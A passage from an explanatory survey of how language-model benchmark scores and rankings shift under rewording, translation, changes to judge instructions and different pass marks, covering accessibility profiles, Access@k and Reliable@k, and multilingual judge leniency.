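GPT-5.1 wrote the Mathlib versions, and reviewers who knew Lean and had taken a comparable course compared them with the originals. They judged 108 pairs fully equivalent and 31 nearly equivalent, and corrected the other 11. A pair counted as nearly equivalent if the purpose of the exercise and the strategy of the proof stayed essentially the same.

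Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar definitions rather than greater mathematical difficulty, but one of their examples suggests that both matter. The exercise, backwards induction, is to prove that a property holds for every number up to n if it holds for n and always passes from a number to the one before it. The best prover succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's. In the Mathlib version, it could cite existing results about addition and order. Tao's version defines a new type of number, so the prover first had to prove the results it needed, which would have been extra work for a person too.

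### Equivalent statements of unequal difficulty

Two logically equivalent statements are either both true or both false, but getting from one to the other can take any amount of work. For *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) had experts reformulate 30 problems. In one original problem, the solver is given a formula for all the weighted averages of three points and must prove that they fill a certain triangle. In the reformulated version, the solver must prove that the triangle is the smallest convex set containing the three points, which also requires showing or recalling that the weighted averages form the smallest convex set.

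Yuan and colleagues conclude that current provers' performance depends on how a problem is presented. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six original problems without solving their reformulations, and never solved a reformulation without solving its original. But a prover insensitive to wording would show the same pattern if many reformulations need an extra idea. For most of the other models, the counts were too small to show much, such as four against two.

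The difficulty of converting one statement into the other is a rough guide to why a model's score drops between them. If a short, routine step connects them, anyone who can prove one should be able to prove the other with little extra effort, so a large drop suggests that the model is sensitive to wording. If the conversion needs a new idea or many supporting results, the drop may not be a defect.

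Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, come closest to testing routine conversions. They produced 5,726 reformulations of 488 problems, each with Lean proofs that it and the original imply each other. They removed by hand any that made a problem trivial or needlessly complicated. In a typical change, x² + 4x + 4 < 20 becomes (x + 2)² < 20. Even such small changes can require a different proof, because Lean may reject a proof written for n + 1 when the statement has 1 + n.

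With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 78.4% of the original problems in the benchmark's validation set and 71.1% of randomly chosen reformulations. In the other half of the benchmark, it solved 61.7% and 59.7%. The same procedure generated the reformulations in both halves, so if they were harder than the originals, the two drops would probably have been similar. Developers use the validation set to choose between versions of a model, and the larger drop there suggests that their choices had favoured provers that did well on those particular wordings, as Olejniczak and colleagues also conclude.

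Some reformulations made problems easier. In several cases the prover failed all 64 attempts at the original but succeeded in at least half of 16 attempts at another version. Dividing 64 attempts among the original and seven reformulations raised its score on the validation set from 79.5% to 81.5%. The score on the original wordings therefore excluded some theorems the prover could prove.

### Translation

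Translating a question into another language also reformulates it, if the translation preserves the meaning. No software can prove that it does, and philosophers disagree about whether there is always a fact of the matter. W. V. Quine argued that incompatible translations could fit everything speakers say and do equally well.

In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) dispute the assumption that every concept in one language has an equivalent in another, and that translating it back recovers the original meaning. They argue that this assumption fails for a limited class of concepts, including honorifics, markers of a speaker's attitude, and words whose meanings have changed over time. For example, the Mandarin phrase *xīnkǔ le*, which acknowledges someone's hard work, can convey differences in rank and a sense of obligation that "good job" leaves out.

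One way to define faithful translation precisely is to represent a concept in each language as a cloud of points, one for every use of the word in a collection of texts, with positions calculated by a language model. A faithful translation has to match the centres of the two languages' clouds and preserve which uses lie close together. If no mapping does both within chosen tolerances, the concept is unalignable. The result depends on the model that places the points, so a mismatch could arise because the model represents one language poorly rather than because of the languages themselves.

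The behavioural evidence is similarly ambiguous. In a small test across 204 languages, the quality of Gemini 2.5 Flash's translations varied with language family, as Hsieh and Lian expected, but also with how much text exists in each language. They accept that the evidence does not rule out more training data as a remedy.

An arithmetic problem about half an hour a day for seven days should keep the same answer when translated into Mandarin, about as reliably as when paraphrased in English. The correct answer to a question about whether a reply is polite enough may change in translation, because it can depend on distinctions that only one of the languages marks. A model could therefore answer the two versions of that question differently and be right both times.

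## Measuring how widely and how reliably a model succeeds across wordings

When a model answers one wording of a question correctly but fails on an equivalent one, most of the studies described so far look for an error in the score. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, from a group at the University of Maryland, instead measures this variation as part of what the model can do. It evaluates how a model handles the underlying question, treating the answer to each wording as one observation.

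### Accessibility

A question's accessibility, A, is the probability that a model succeeds on a formulation drawn at random from all the reasonable ways of asking it. The template, decoding settings and marking rule stay fixed. The Maryland researchers estimate A as the share of tested formulations that the model gets right. A model that answers the planet question correctly in six of eight formulations has an estimated accessibility of 0.75.

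Each question has its own accessibility, and together these numbers form the model's accessibility profile. Their average is the chance of success on a random question in a random wording. The latent share is the proportion of questions the model solves in at least one wording (A above 0), and the reliable share is the proportion it solves in every wording (A = 1). The researchers call a question brittle if the model solves it in some wordings but not others. If the benchmark's original wording is among those tested, ordinary accuracy lies between the reliable share and the latent share.

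Two further measures describe what happens over k attempts, each in a freshly drawn wording. Access@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and Reliable@k is the chance that all of them do. Both are averages over questions:

Access@k = E[1 − (1 − A)ᵏ]

Reliable@k = E[Aᵏ]

Similar measures already existed for repeated runs of one prompt. Researchers who test code generation use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts work. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly required success on every prompt in a group of ten related prompts. GPT-5 followed the instructions in 95.9% of the original prompts, but it succeeded on all ten prompts in only 78.4% of the groups. Some of the related prompts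 changed the task, for example from writing at least 400 words to writing around 450, so the drop is not due to wording alone. When the groups consisted of the original and three rephrasings, GPT-5 succeeded on all four prompts in 90.4% of them.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose that two models answer the same four questions, and treat their accessibilities as exact.

| Measure | Model one | Model two |
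|---|---|---|
| Accessibility of the four questions | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Average | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Latent share | 75% | 100% |
| Reliable share | 25% | 0% |
| Access@2 | 54.7% | 67.2% |
| Reliable@2 | 32.8% | 20.3% |
| Access@5 | 68.3% | 91.7% |
| Reliable@5 | 25.8% | 2.4% |

For model one, Reliable@2 is (1² + 0.5² + 0.25² + 0²)/4, or 32.8%. Dividing this by the average gives the chance that a success in one wording will repeat in another, which is 75% for model one and 46% for model two.

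For any question, 1 − (1 − A)² + A² = 2A, so Access@2 and Reliable@2 add to twice the average. If two models have the same average, the one that scores higher on Access@2 therefore scores lower on Reliable@2 by the same amount. For each threshold, the Maryland researchers also plot the share of questions whose accessibility reaches it. They prove that if two models have equal averages and their curves cross once, the model with the higher curve at thresholds above the crossing does at least as well on Reliable@k, and no better on Access@k, for every k. Model one and model two meet this condition.

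With real data, the accessibilities are estimates, and squaring an estimate overstates reliability. If a model gets two wordings out of four right, squaring 0.5 gives 0.25, but only one of the six possible pairs of wordings contains two successes, which gives 0.17. The researchers avoid the overstatement by counting combinations of different wordings.

### Which model is better for which use

Model two is the better choice if retrying is easy and there is a way to recognise a correct answer, as when a programmer runs tests on generated code. Without such a check, Access@k overstates how useful a model is. For example, someone who asks a factual question in five ways and gets three different answers may not know which one to believe.

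Model one, which always gets some questions right and always fails on others, is better when users keep asking the same question and a single wrong answer does serious harm. An airline whose customers ask about refunds in their own words might prefer this model because staff can find the questions it fails on and answer those themselves.

The two models are equally good for people who each ask one question once, since only the average matters. The Maryland researchers also recommend Reliable@k for systems that pass a model's outputs to later components automatically. This advice fits a system that asks the same question repeatedly. But if two steps involve different questions, drawn independently, the chance that both succeed is 0.4375², or 19.1%, for either model.

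### Six benchmarks

The study covers six benchmarks, with 18 to 21 models on each, plus further versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering. The benchmarks are SimpleQA, GSM8K, MMLU, MATH-500 (a sample of MATH), TruthfulQA (whose questions invite common misconceptions) and BFCL (which requires the model to call software functions). GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, varying either the sentence structure or the tone. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared more than 80% of their words with the original, then kept only those that other language models judged equivalent. Each question had at least five usable formulations, with a median of 7 to 10 depending on the benchmark.

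The table gives the median across models for each measure.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliable share | Latent share | Brittle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

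A model's result on the original wording of a question is sometimes unrepresentative of its results across wordings. On TruthfulQA, the typical model's result on the original wording differed from its result on most wordings for 15.3% of questions.

Five people checked 1,072 pairs of formulations from three of the benchmarks and agreed with the automatic checks on 96.9% to 98.0% of them. Even this small error rate matters when a model has to succeed on every wording. If paraphrases are faulty independently at the 2.3% rate of disagreement found for GSM8K, a question with six paraphrases has a 13% chance of having at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.977⁶). A fault doesn't always change the mark, and the reviewers may have erred too, but faulty paraphrases could account for a substantial part of the 19.7% brittle share. They should distort comparisons between models less, since every model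 received the same paraphrases.

### Nearly tied models

Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the models in opposite orders in 62 (53%) of 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points. Many reversals, some of them tiny, are expected when averages are this close. With k = 2, for example, two models with exactly equal averages must rank in opposite orders unless they tie.

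The size of the reversals is better evidence. Both gaps exceeded 2 points in 11 of the 118 pairs, and in 8 of those the researchers could rule out chance for both gaps. In the largest such case, on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had averages within 0.1 points of each other, but LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. Large reversals are uncommon, even among models that look tied.

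On BFCL, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B solved more questions in at least one wording than GPT-5.4 mini did, but fewer in all wordings. Someone who retried until the model succeeded would need on average 1.92 attempts per solvable question with Qwen3-1.7B and 1.50 with GPT-5.4 mini, partly because Qwen3-1.7B's average covers more questions.

Most of the models in the study are small or old, but the same trade-off appears in newer ones when researchers repeat tasks without rewording them. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), each model attempted 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, but its estimated chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts was only 17.6%. The highest estimate was 47.5%, for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts but second on this measure.

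### Rewording compared with resampling

Since models vary this much when the prompt stays the same, some of the brittleness in the Maryland study could be due to chance. The researchers tested this with four models on three benchmarks, or 12 settings in all. Each model answered seven formulations of every question five times at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 settings, two answers to a question differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when the wording was the same. On TruthfulQA, pairs of Qwen3-8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it changed. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly, which left little room for variation.

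The direction of this result follows from the arithmetic if wording has any effect at all. Let p be the probability of success on one wording. On average, answers to different wordings disagree more often than answers to the same wording by

2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across the wordings of a question. The size of the difference is therefore more informative than its direction. For Qwen3-8B it is 10.6 points, about three fifths of the disagreement between wordings.

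Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five attempts succeeded by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Developers who measure reliability by rerunning a single prompt will therefore overestimate how reliable the model is for users who rephrase.

Even with this control, chance still affects the profiles, because each formulation was run only once, with greedy decoding. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K runs for four models, only 1.2% to 2.3% of individual results changed, but the estimated accessibility changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of questions. *Brittlebench* (2026), which divides the variation in results into item difficulty, wording and run-to-run noise, also uses one run per wording and therefore treats its estimate for wording as an upper bound. The same caution applies to the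 brittle shares in the Maryland study.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also separates consistency across runs from robustness to rewording. It defines robustness to rewording as accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Like an average score, this ratio hides changes in individual answers that cancel out, but an accessibility profile records them.

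### Larger models

The Maryland researchers compared profiles before and after 119 changes to a model or its prompt, including 48 increases in model size. On GSM8K, an increase in size raised accuracy on average from 88.0% to 94.6% and the reliable share from 67.7% to 81.0%. One would expect the reliable share, the stricter measure, to change more because errors compound across wordings, as with the consistency scores for theorems.

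Rabanser and colleagues studied 15 models working as agents and found, less encouragingly, that reliability improved only slightly as accuracy rose. The two findings are compatible because the measures differ. Rabanser and colleagues designed theirs to be independent of accuracy, so an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it, whereas the reliable share counts only consistent success.

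The researchers emphasise that changing the model makes some questions less accessible even when accuracy rises. The evidence for this on GSM8K is weak. Moving to a larger model made 24% of questions more accessible and 5% less accessible, but rerunning the same model also made 2.6% to 5.8% less accessible.

### Reasoning in Qwen3

Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason first. The table shows how switching on reasoning changed the results, averaged over six model sizes.

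| Benchmark | Accuracy | Latent share | Reliable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.5% to 54.0% | 69.7% to 80.0% | 13.7% to 23.9% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% to 92.9% | 96.4% to 97.4% | 70.5% to 78.3% |
| MATH-500 | 84.4% to 93.7% | 92.9% to 97.6% | 65.7% to 77.2% |
| BFCL | 70.6% to 74.9% | 80.9% to 87.5% | 51.4% to 55.2% |
| MMLU | 70.1% to 67.1% | 86.3% to 89.5% | 51.6% to 40.6% |

MMLU differs from the other benchmarks. Accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, but 25% of questions became more accessible and 32% became less so. The models solved more questions in at least one wording but far fewer in every wording. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 6.2 points while its reliable share fell by 4.4 points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 7.1 points and its reliable share by 23.2 points.

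Qwen3's developers, by contrast, reported in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that reasoning raised scores on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU, at all six model sizes. Qwen3-32B, for example, rose from 85.7% to 90.9%. The developers sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, while the Maryland researchers used greedy decoding by default. Qwen's *Quickstart* warns against combining greedy decoding with reasoning because it can degrade performance and make the model repeat itself endlessly.

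Occasional failures of this kind could produce much of the pattern. If reasoning went wrong at random in 3.4% of answers and nothing else changed, the chance of avoiding such a failure across all seven wordings would be 0.966⁷, or about 79%. That alone would reduce a reliable share of 51.6% to about 41%. Greedy decoding may not be the cause, because it did not prevent gains on the other four benchmarks. Dong and colleagues also used greedy decoding by default. They found that more reasoning usually made models follow related instructions more reliably but had the opposite effect on Qwen3-32B, which they attributed to inappropriate patterns of reasoning. Repeating the MMLU runs at the recommended temperature would be a simple test of whether greedy decoding is responsible. Until someone does this, the MMLU result is evidence only about Qwen3 under one decoding setting.

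### What "reliable" and "latent" mean

A question counts as reliable if the model succeeded on every wording the researchers tried. With seven wordings, this is weak evidence, because a question with a true accessibility of 0.9 would still pass 48% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a question's accessibility was at least 0.95, an evaluator would need the model to succeed on all of 59 randomly drawn wordings. Like the conditional inconsistency rates for theorems, the reliable share cannot improve as evaluators add wordings. Reliable@5 avoids this problem because it always refers to five attempts, however many wordings the evaluator tested.

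The latent share has the opposite weakness, since more wordings give a model more chances to succeed by luck. A model that guessed at random on each of seven wordings of a four-option question would get at least one right 87% of the time, which is also the median latent share on MMLU. The models clearly knew many of the answers, but one success in seven attempts is poor evidence that they knew a particular one. In an earlier study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, the Maryland group (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) took such successes as a sign that models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. That inference is safer on SimpleQA, where a model must produce the answer itself and can rarely guess it.

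Measuring a profile need not take more answers than computing an ordinary score. The researchers found that testing two wordings of half the questions, instead of one wording of all of them, usually gave estimates within 5 points of the full results on the four larger benchmarks. That is accurate enough to reveal a large brittle share but not to separate nearly tied models, where the researchers consider profiles most useful.

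### The model or the model with its users

The results also depend on where the wordings come from. Faghih and colleagues argue that carefully checked paraphrases understate the variety of real requests, so models should be at least as unstable in practice. This is plausible for requests with typos or missing details, but real users may also favour a few common phrasings that models handle well, while a paraphraser instructed to sound "confident" or "inquisitive" may produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. Only a sample of real requests could show which effect is larger.

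Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in 90% of formal wordings and 30% of casual ones. Its accessibility is 0.78 for users who write formally 80% of the time and 0.42 for users who do so 20% of the time. A second model that succeeds in 60% of both kinds is worse for the first group and better for the second. Accessibility is therefore a property of a model together with a population of users, although the success rate for each kind of wording depends on the model alone. The Maryland researchers weight all their formulations equally and suggest, as an extension, weighting them by how often people use them.

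Weighting the wordings would not fix the latent and reliable shares, which depend only on which wordings count as possible. A question is brittle if the model fails on even one rare phrasing. As evaluators include stranger wordings, the true reliable share can shrink towards zero even though ordinary users notice no difference. The share of questions with a success rate above a threshold such as 0.95 would be more stable, but estimating it takes many more wordings than the study used.

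Access@k and Reliable@k also assume that each attempt uses an independently drawn wording, but one person's wordings tend to resemble each other. In an extreme case, a model always answers correctly for half of its users and never for the other half. The question's accessibility is 0.5, so Access@5 is 97% and Reliable@5 is 3%. But if all users keep to their own way of writing, half succeed on all five attempts and the other half on none. To predict how often retrying helps, an evaluator would need to collect several wordings from each user and analyse them by user instead of pooling them.

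## Instructions to model judges and the choice of reference answer

When a model judge does the marking, the same answers can also get a different score if someone changes the judge's instructions, the language of those instructions, or the reference answer or performance level that counts as success.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as judges on 12 datasets. For each task, they started from an existing judge prompt and had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases. For example, the judge had to decide whether a response was "understandable" under one prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" under a paraphrase. Three annotators compared the prompts in pairs and rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average.

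The researchers measured agreement mainly with Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Five runs of an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89, so random variation between runs had little effect. Across the five wordings, kappa averaged 0.40 according to the paper's table but 0.24 according to its text. Ten people who rated answers under the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80, or 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure.

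Part of the judges' disagreement comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. Agreement was only 0.28 when judges rated general quality on a ten-point scale, but Fleiss' kappa treats a change from 7 to 8 on that scale as complete disagreement. The prompts for this task, adapted from the benchmark MT-Bench, also aren't true paraphrases of each other. One asks about helpfulness, depth and creativity, and another about accuracy and completeness, so a good judge could give the same answer different ratings.

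Subasic and colleagues then had a single judge mark four models (GPT-4o, GPT-oss-120B, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.6-Plus) under each of the five wordings. The table gives Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings, averaged over pairs of wordings.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| General quality, everyday dialogue | 1.00 |
| Dialogue quality, Topical-Chat | 0.83 |
| General quality, dialogue with personas | 0.80 |
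| Summary quality, SummEval | 0.64 |
| Correctness of answers, SQuAD v2 | 0.18 |

A tau of 0.18 means that about 41% of model pairs change order between two wordings, compared with 50% for random rankings. On SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short passages, GPT-4o ranked from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus from first to fourth.

The rankings were least stable on SQuAD v2, which is surprising because the judges' individual verdicts were unusually stable there. It was one of only two cases in which average agreement exceeded 0.61, the level Subasic and colleagues treat as acceptable. The rankings probably changed because the four models were nearly tied. If two models' averages over 100 answers differ by 0.02 on a five-point scale, lowering one of the higher-scoring model's verdicts from 5 to 2 reverses their order. On general quality, the judge's ratings varied much more, but the gaps between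 models were presumably larger.

### Reversed labels and the width of the scale

A judge can appear inconsistent because its answer labels have changed meaning. An early version of *JudgeSense*, a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to wording, asked nine judges about factual accuracy with five templates. YES meant that the response was accurate in four of the templates, but that it contained errors in the fifth. The scoring therefore counted judges as inconsistent when they correctly gave opposite answers to the fifth template and the other four.

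Five templates make ten pairs, four of which include the reversed template, so this error would make a perfectly consistent judge seem to contradict itself on 50 of the 125 comparisons (40%). The researchers excluded six comparisons that a model had judged not equivalent. If all six involved the reversed template, 44 of the remaining 119 (37.0%) would still count as contradictions. Eight of the nine judges had rates between 36.8% and 37.1%. The researchers have since withdrawn that version's data, but they stand by the inference that a rate shared by such different models must come from the benchmark.

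The same version also made judges look more consistent than they were. When asked which of two responses was better, eight judges chose the one labelled A every time and so received a perfect consistency score.

The current version has 25 judges and 880 items, keeps the labels in one direction and swaps the order of paired responses. It measures how much less often a judge repeats its verdict when the instruction is reworded than when the identical prompt is rerun. On average, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points for 1-to-5 ratings of a summary's coherence, 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 points for choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 points for choosing the more relevant of two passages. As in the Maryland study of accessibility, the size of the change matters more than its direction.

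Coherence stands out mainly because its scale has more points. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the drop shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. The drop on this task also varied widely by judge, from 6.2 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 33.2 for Llama 3 8B. No person or model rated the current instruction pairs for equivalence, so some of the remaining effect could reflect differences in meaning between the paired instructions.

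Chance can affect a judge's ratings more than wording does when the judge runs under less controlled conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an identical prompt the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when called directly, but only 68.4% of the time inside software for running agents, which sent it items in batches of 50.

### Why a judge is only a partial cure

These results are compatible with the stable scores that Hua and colleagues obtained with a model judge. Hua and colleagues varied the tested models' prompts and kept the judge's instructions fixed, whereas Subasic and colleagues kept the answers fixed and varied the judge's instructions. A judge can recognise the same answer in many formats and still apply a slightly different standard when someone rewords its instructions. Averaging over a hundred templates for the tested model would not reduce the error from the wording of the judge's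 instructions if every answer went to the judge with the same instructions.

The tasks also differ in how much they leave to interpretation. Deciding whether an answer matches a short reference leaves little. The SQuAD v2 judge also had a reference, but it had to rate correctness from 1 to 5, so it had to decide how serious an omission was. The factual questions in *JudgeSense* allow only two verdicts but provide no reference, so the judge must rely on its own knowledge. An evaluator who wants stable marks should therefore use a good reference and a simple verdict if the task allows them, and otherwise test several wordings of the instructions.

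Combining scores from several wordings may help, but the evidence is hard to interpret. Subasic and colleagues kept only scores that more than half of the five wordings produced. On one dataset of conversations, these scores had a correlation of 0.63 with human ratings, compared with 0.54 for the average of all five. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, 41% of items had no majority score. Those items are probably the hardest to judge, so dropping them could raise the correlation even if the remaining scores were no better.

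### Incomplete reference answers

A reference answer can cause an error that rewording won't fix. A judge is supposed to mark answers against the reference it receives, even if that reference omits other correct answers. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) assumes a single reference for simplicity, though some benchmarks supply several.

Suppose the question asks for a planet with no moons and the reference is "Venus". "Mercury" is also correct. A judge that follows the reference strictly will reject it, but one that relies on its own knowledge may accept it. Emphasizing the reference slightly more in the instructions could change the verdict. The correctness prompts from *Prompt Lottery* require all the information in the reference but allow extra information, so under them "Mercury and Venus" should pass and "Mercury" should fail. Adding Mercury to the list of accepted answers would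 remove the problem.

A related problem is that some SQuAD v2 questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. If a judge receives an empty reference for these questions and is told to look for all the information in the reference, it is unclear what would count as a correct response. This might have contributed to the unstable rankings.

### Judging the same content in different languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight evaluators the same questions and responses in 23 languages, using professional translations. Four were language models that rated responses from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which output a numerical score and are mainly used to train other models. The language models' average ratings differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between the most leniently and most strictly judged languages. Scores were among the highest in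 Hindi and Hebrew and among the lowest in Italian and French. Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores.

The language models also received their scoring instructions in translation, which could explain part of the shift, but the reward models received no instructions and showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suspected that evaluators give higher scores when they are less certain. Higher uncertainty went with higher scores across languages, but within a single language the relationship was inconsistent and often reversed for chat responses.

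Developers usually test an evaluator by checking whether it prefers the better of two responses. This test misses the shift, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their order unchanged. On safety questions, one reward model chose the better response 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with the same pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A developer who compared a model's Hindi and Italian scores could similarly conclude that the model was better in one language when the judge was only more lenient in it.

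Some language effects are less consistent in direction. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) reports that changing the language of a comparison changed 10.7% to 14.4% of judges' verdicts, with no general preference for English. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) reports that prompting judges in the language of the content moved different judges' scores in opposite directions, so an average over judges would hide the effect.

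*Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban, 2026) had six language models judge the same outputs of coding agents in eight languages. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave higher scores depended on the language. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's scores averaged 35.6 points above GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points below in Spanish.

One proposed correction needs no human ratings. For each judge and language, it takes the average score, subtracts the judge's average over languages and the language's average over judges, and adds the overall average. The result is how far the judge departs in that language from its usual position relative to the other judges, and the method subtracts this amount from the judge's scores in that language. In an invented example with two judges, judge A averages 80 in English and 70 over all languages, the English average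 over both judges is 70, and the overall average is 67.5, so judge A's departure in English is 80 − 70 − 70 + 67.5 = 7.5.

| Scores | Judge A | Judge B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Spanish, original | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| English, corrected | 72.5 | 67.5 | 70 |
| Spanish, corrected | 67.5 | 62.5 | 65 |

After the correction, judge A scores 5 points above judge B in both languages. The correction always puts the judges in the same order in every language on the data used to calculate it, so this agreement is not evidence that the order is right. It also leaves each language's average unchanged, so it cannot remove leniency that all judges share, such as the leniency Zhou and colleagues found.

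Mahmood and colleagues offer human preferences as outside evidence. They averaged five judges' scores and report that the correction raised agreement with people from 68.7% to 76.6%. But the correction, as they define it, cannot change an average over all the judges, because the adjustments within each language sum to zero. The gain must come from something else in the procedure, possibly the handling of ties, which counted as disagreement with the human preference.

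Their argument about when to use the correction is more persuasive. Suppose judge A gives low scores in Spanish because it misunderstands requirements written in Spanish. Someone who wants one ranking of judges for all languages may treat this as bias and remove it, but someone choosing a judge for Spanish work needs to know about it because it reflects the judge's competence in Spanish.

### Pass marks and scales that continue above them

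Agent benchmarks often compare a run with a reference performance instead of a reference answer. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) scored the same published runs in several ways, including runs from ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that award points for solution quality. When the pass mark was the median human contestant, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and nearly half of all runs beat that contestant.

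The alternative is a scale that continues above the reference. If J is the result of a valid run, J₀ a baseline and J₁ the reference, the score is

s = log(J / J₀) / log(J₁ / J₀)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. With a baseline of 500 points and a reference of 1,000, a run that earns 1,000 points scores 1 and a run that earns 2,000 scores 2. A pass mark of 1,000 would treat them as equal.

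The table shows how many tiers each method finds among the top ten models, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency. A new tier starts where a model is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. The capped score gives partial credit for results below the reference but no extra credit for results above it.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Capped | Continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
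| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On ALE-Bench, pass-or-fail scoring cannot separate any of the top ten, while the continuing scale divides them into three tiers. Partial credit below the reference makes no difference there, because the differences that separate them are in scores above it. On MLE-bench, where few runs beat the reference, the continuing scale gives one tier fewer than pass-or-fail scoring. A finer scale is therefore useful mainly when the pass mark has become too easy to reach.

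Raising the pass mark by using the contest winner as the reference split the top ten of the newer ALE-Bench models into two tiers, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 scored zero on every contest. Dong and colleagues argue that any single pass mark distinguishes models only within a limited range of ability.

They also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The tests for these 13 measure a quantity such as speed but report only whether it passed a threshold. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass or fail. On one task all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median solution was 10.9 times as fast as the starting point, while the other two models' medians were 1.3 times as fast. With three attempts per task, this is better evidence of a difference on that task than of an overall ranking.

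A more detailed score cannot correct a faulty test. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, while neighbouring agents in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. The stricter tests reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random would, so the order of neighbours was mostly noise under either set of tests.

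### Which shifts concern the tested model

A judge that understood every instruction and made no mistakes would give an answer the same score under two equivalent instructions. If a real judge gives different scores, the difference is a judging error, which the evaluator can reduce by testing several wordings or judges. The same holds when an answer is translated, provided the translation preserves everything relevant to its quality. If the tested model wrote a separate answer in each language, its competence may also differ between them, and the evaluator needs people who read both languages to separate that difference from any difference in the judge's leniency.

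Even an ideal judge would give a model different scores when comparing it with the median contestant and with the winner. Both scores would be correct, because a model may beat most people and lose to the best, so the two scores measure different things. Averaging them would not bring an evaluator closer to a single true score. A company that only needs a database query to finish within a second can reasonably use pass or fail, while one that pays for computing time also needs to know how much faster the query runs.

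## Whether rankings of models survive rewording

Someone choosing between two models may not mind that rewording a benchmark lowers their scores, as long as the better model still scores higher. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* distinguishes, for datasets in general, between comparing models and making a claim about what one model can do. The comparison can hold despite distortions that affect every model equally, but the claim requires a valid score. The table gives invented scores for three models under three wordings of one benchmark.

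| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 74% | 73% |
| B | 76% | 70% | 75% |
| C | 60% | 54% | 55% |

Wording 2 lowers every model's score by 6 points, so the order stays the same. Wording 3 lowers A's score by 7 points but B's by only 1. This 6-point difference is larger than A's original lead of 4 points, so B overtakes A. C stays last because it started 16 points behind B. Statisticians call an effect that differs between models, like that of wording 3, an interaction between model and wording.

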